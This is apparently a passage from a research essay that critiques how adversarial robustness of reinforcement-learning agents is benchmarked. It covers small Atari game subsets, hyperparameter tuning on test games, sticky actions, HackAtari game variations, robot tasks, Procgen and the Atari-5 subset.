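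The problem extends beyond robustness research. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) found 17 algorithms with published results on all 57 games, only one of which came from a research group outside Google or DeepMind. It points out that researchers therefore pick their own subsets of games, which adds bias and makes papers harder to compare.

Robust training may also work better on the simplified versions of the games that these papers use. The PA-AD paper points out that SA-DQN and RADIAL see a single frame where most agents see a stack of four, and that SA-DQN chooses among at most six actions in games that offer up to 18. Both changes make robust training easier, and they mean that two results on the same game can come from different tasks. Under a PA-AD attack with a budget of one grey level, SA-DQN lost no points in the simplified Bank Heist, while an A2C agent with the same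 kind of defence fell from 1,029 points to 836 in the ordinary version. The two agents also use different training algorithms, so the simplification may explain only part of the gap.

### When one game decides the ranking

Li and colleagues attacked four defended DQN agents with PGD at a budget of three grey levels. The table gives the fraction of its clean return that each agent kept under attack, calculated from average scores.

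| Defence | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| RADIAL | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| WocaR | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| CAR-DQN | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The undefended agent got the lowest possible score in Pong and zero in the other three games, so all four games show that the defences have some effect. Only Road Runner shows much difference between the defences, so it largely determines how they rank on the four-game mean. Without it, CAR-DQN drops from second place to last, and less than two percentage points separate the four defences.

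This is partly because no agent can win a game of Pong by more than 21 points, so any two agents that return nearly every ball look equally good. A bigger budget can reveal differences between them. At five grey levels, SA-DQN fell to −19.6 in Pong while the other three stayed above 20. A researcher who tests Pong only at budgets of one or three grey levels therefore learns little about which defence is best.

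The ranking can also turn on a game that seems unimportant. Suppose two defences keep these fractions of their clean returns:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.775 |
| Defence B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.750 |

On all four games, A leads by 0.775 to 0.750. If the researcher had left out either game 1 or game 2, B would lead by 0.733 to 0.700. Without game 3, they would tie. A would keep its lead only if the game left out were game 4, where A fails. Any of these sets of three games would look reasonable in a paper.

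If the four games were a random draw from a large collection, the standard error of A's lead of 0.025 would be about 0.14. Reducing that error to half the lead would take more than 500 games, and Atari doesn't have that many. The mean is therefore not enough to rank A and B, though they do differ. A is better in most games, but B's worst result is better than A's. Someone who has to rely on the defence in an untested game might well prefer B.

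### Tuning on the games that test the method

A researcher who develops a defence on four games and then tests it on the same four can't tell how much of the result comes from choosing settings that suit those games. This can happen in good faith, since every method has settings that somebody has to choose.

In CAR-DQN, the setting λ controls how much each training step concentrates on the worst errors in a batch of experience. At zero, training uses only the single worst error, and at infinity it weights all of them equally. Li and colleagues used a value of 1. Without an attack, an agent trained with λ at zero scored the same in Pong as one trained with λ at 1, and 4% to 5% less in Freeway and Bank Heist. In Road Runner, it scored 25,160 instead of 49,500. Someone who tuned the method on only the first three games would have thought λ hardly mattered and missed the large drop in Road Runner.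 Other games may be similarly sensitive to the setting.

One remedy is to hold out some games. The researcher picks them before tuning starts, runs the finished method on them once, and reports the results separately from those on the familiar four.

### Memorised play and sticky actions

The deterministic Atari emulator lets an agent score well with memorised moves. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls this "open-loop" play because the agent doesn't react to the screen.

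This possibility is a problem for research on observation attacks, because an agent that ignores the screen keeps its full return under any of them. A neural network does take the screen as input, but if the game and the policy are both deterministic and every episode starts the same way, it receives the same frames each time. It then has to act well on only one path through the game, and fifty episodes may contain no more information than one. This could raise or lower measured robustness. The agent looks perfectly robust if the attack can't change any action on that path, but a single changed action may put it in a position it has never seen and make its return collapse.

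Sticky actions are meant to prevent memorised play. With ς as the probability that the game repeats the previous action, the agent's move becomes:

$$a_t^{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

The usual value of ς, the probability that the game repeats the previous move instead of making the new one, is 0.25. If a memorised sequence needs ten changes of move in a row, and the game makes one random draw per decision, all ten happen on time with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

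Machado and colleagues tested sticky actions on a DQN and on the Brute, an algorithm that exploits determinism by memorising moves. In the deterministic version of Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points and the DQN 3,501, but with sticky actions the Brute fell to 308 and the DQN only to 3,123. In Beam Rider, the Brute fell from 1,132 to 428 and the DQN from 4,687 to 4,552. The DQNs' small losses show that they hadn't simply memorised their games.

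The zoos differ in their use of sticky actions. RL Baselines3 Zoo trained its Atari agents on version 4 of the games, without sticky actions. The Atari Zoo's DQN and Rainbow agents came from the Dopamine package. *Dopamine* (2018), the paper on that package, says that sticky actions are on by default and reports that Rainbow beats DQN with or without them, although the scores change. Anyone who compares those two agents with the Atari Zoo's other five algorithms should check whether each agent was trained with sticky actions before attributing a difference to the algorithm.

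Determinism is useful in experiments such as Fujimoto and colleagues' attack study, where it provides an exact control. The method can still work with sticky actions, as long as the attacked and unattacked copies get the same random draws.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

If four games are to represent many, an agent that does well in one should at least do well in a slightly different version of it. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool for testing this. The source code of the Atari games isn't available, so the tool changes the emulator's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one group of memory cells holds the colours of the cars and another controls their movement. Writing the same value to every cell in the first group can make all the cars black, and doing the same in the second makes them all drive at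 the same speed.

The best-known example is a "lazy" opponent in Pong. The computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good clue to where the ball is. HackAtari freezes that paddle while the ball travels towards the agent. The agent's task is unchanged, and if anything the opponent is easier to beat.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original games for 10 million frames, with three seeds, and tested them on both the original and changed versions. They also trained new agents on the changed games, and had at least three people practise on the original before playing both versions.

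| Game and change | PPO, original | Same PPO, changed | PPO trained on the change | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Freeway, equal speeds | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
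| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

In the first six rows, agents trained on the changed game did well, so the game was still playable and the original agents failed because of what they had learned. The most striking result is in Pong, where the agent seems to have learned to watch its opponent's paddle at least as much as the ball. Such an agent's robustness in Pong depends partly on how well its network tracks that paddle under attack, and most other games have no such clue.

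The last row is weaker evidence of a bad habit than it appears, because the PPO agent trained without enemies also scored zero. The original agents earned their points by punching monkeys, and without monkeys the only large rewards are at the end of a route that PPO never found. The human figures are rough because they come from very few players. PPO's −12.6 in the changed Pong is about what people scored in either version.

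HackAtari changes the game itself and shows the victim the result accurately, whereas a pixel attack falsifies the victim's view of an unchanged game. HackAtari's changes are not chosen to hurt a particular victim, and each lasts for the whole episode. No epsilon limits their size, so recolouring a car can move a pixel by a hundred grey levels or more. The right action may change too, as it does in a new maze. A policy certified against every change of one grey level therefore has no guarantee on HackAtari, and a policy that fails on HackAtari may still withstand small pixel attacks. Readers could take a claim that a policy is "robust in Pong" to cover both kinds of change.

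One objection is that the changed games might just be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to answer it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by concentrating on simplifications. By then HackAtari had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In one, all the cars in Freeway stand still, so crossing the road is trivial. In another, the shields in Space Invaders move sideways by one to three pixels, which people often don't notice.

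Blüml and colleagues tested five deep learning algorithms (DQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA) and several object-centric agents, which work with a list of the objects on the screen or with a picture reduced to those objects. The agents had trained on 17 games for 200 million frames with sticky actions at 0.25, and were tested on one to four variations of each game. Every agent's score dropped significantly across the variations. Of the deep agents, IMPALA, which uses a more complex network than the others, still averaged above the human reference score on the changed games. SCoBots, an object-centric method, lost the least, at 20%. They conclude that the network's design affects adaptation more than the choice of training algorithm does.

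So sticky actions did not solve this problem. They make an agent cope with small timing errors, but the opponent's paddle in Pong still follows the ball just as closely, and an agent can keep relying on the paddle.

To check that the variations weren't simply harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people online for 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and a variation of it for 15 minutes each. They report that people kept up their performance in many of the variations. The comparison with policies isn't quite even, since people already know about balls, roads and mazes. That hardly matters for premise 6, because if a policy's competence doesn't carry over from Pong to Pong with a slower opponent, there is little reason to assume that its robustness carries over to an unrelated game.

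### Robots and generated levels

Many defence papers also test on simulated robots, usually Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant. These have no score cap like the one that makes defences look alike in Pong, and they have few enough inputs for learned attackers to train properly. The defences also rank differently on them. The table shows the lowest average return that Li and colleagues found across six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

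| Defence | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 1,286 | 997 | 1,443 | 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 993 | 426 | 1,327 | 2,364 |
| WocaR | 1,171 | 1,064 | 2,270 | 1,830 |
| CAR-PPO | 1,652 | 4,303 | 4,860 | 3,099 |

The Atari results do not predict which defence works best on each robot. RADIAL, the clear winner in Road Runner, is last on three of the four robots. A weak agent may be part of the reason, since RADIAL's Walker policy earned only 2,531 points without an attack, compared with 4,622 for undefended PPO. Excluding CAR-PPO, the best defence is SA-PPO on Hopper, WocaR on Walker and HalfCheetah, and RADIAL on Ant, where it barely beats SA-PPO.

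CAR-PPO wins on every robot, but tuning affects the size of its lead. Li and colleagues set λ to 100 for Walker, 1,000 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and 10,000 for Ant. With 1,000 everywhere, the method would still have come first on all four. On Walker, though, its worst result would have been 1,362 instead of 4,303, and its lead over the next-best defence would have shrunk from 304% to 28%. Anyone using the method on a fifth robot won't know the right λ in advance, so the smaller lead may be closer to what they get at first.

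The four robot tasks are also a small sample. They all come from one simulator and all involve moving forward on legs, so they broaden the evidence but don't make it representative.

In Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated games that Delfosse and colleagues describe, a program builds the levels and varies their layout, backgrounds and objects, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route. A researcher can train an agent on some levels and attack it on others, which an ordinary Atari game doesn't allow. The varied backgrounds also make Procgen a harder test of vision than Pong, where a bright ball on a plain background is still easy to see after a change of three grey levels.

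Researchers have to measure the clean return again on the new levels, as they do when the game version changes. Otherwise, they will blame the attack for points the agent lost because the levels were unfamiliar.

Generated levels do not guarantee that an agent learns the intended task either. CoinRun, a Procgen game, rewards the agent for reaching a coin, but earlier research cited by Delfosse and colleagues found that agents learned to run to the end of the level instead. Varying the scenery did not prevent this, just as sticky actions did not stop Pong agents from watching the wrong paddle.

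### Can five games stand in for 57?

The best argument for small sets comes from Aitchison and colleagues, who asked which games best predict an algorithm's median score over all 57. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms and put them on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human 100. They then tried the possible sets of five games, fitting a linear model to each:

$$\log_{10}(1+\hat m) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} c_i \, \log_{10}\big(1+\max(0, z_i)\big)$$

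z is the algorithm's score on each of the five games, m̂ is the predicted median, and the weights c are fitted to the data. The logarithm keeps a few very large scores from dominating.

The best set, called Atari-5, consists of Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Its predictions are typically within about 10% of the true median and take less than a tenth of the compute. Ten well-chosen games capture 80% of the variation in (log) scores across the whole benchmark. Small sets work because scores in many of the games are correlated, so an algorithm that does well at Phoenix tends to do well at many other games.

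This supports using small sets in general but does little to justify the usual four games, none of which is in Atari-5. Pong alone barely predicts the median, most likely because nearly every algorithm reaches the game's maximum score. The choice of games matters more than the number. The seven games in the original DQN paper, which include Pong, give an error of 38.9%, while Name This Game alone gives 27.4%.

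Even for clean scores, a 10% error is too large to separate algorithms with similar results. IQN, a DQN variant, has a true median of 237 and Rainbow has 227, but Atari-5 estimates 215 and 225, which reverses their order. The 10% figure may also be slightly too low, because Aitchison and colleagues picked the best of nearly four million possible sets of games. The error was 12.2% on Go-Explore, an algorithm outside their data that used a much longer time limit. They were surprised that it was so small, but they still advise against using Atari-5 when the game settings have changed.

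The finding may not carry over to attacked scores, because an attack is a larger change than a longer time limit. Clean scores tend to rise together across games because a better learning algorithm helps in almost all of them, but robustness may not follow the same pattern. The four defended agents above kept nearly all of their scores in Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist, and those results did not show which of them would keep 91% in Road Runner and which would keep 44%.

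The formula also treats every score at or below random play as zero. This rarely matters for clean scores, but a successful attack often pushes a policy down to that level, where bad and disastrous results are both recorded as zero. The median is also a poor target, because a defence that kept its full return in 30 games and lost everything in the other 27 would have a median retained fraction of 100%.

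Coarser findings may generalize better to other games. Undefended DQN agents collapsed under attack in all four of the usual games, and in the 2017 experiment by Huang and colleagues, DQN was the most fragile algorithm in three of four games. A few games are probably enough to show that ordinary agents are easy to attack, but not to show which of two good defences is better.

Someone could test this with the Atari Zoo, which has at least 17 finished policies for each of 55 games. Running one attack that needs little compute on all of them would show whether attacked scores correlate across games as clean scores do. The results would also show whether a version of Atari-5 for robustness is worth looking for, and which games belong in it. The test would not settle the question for learned attackers, which must be trained separately for every policy, or for defended agents, which the zoo lacks.
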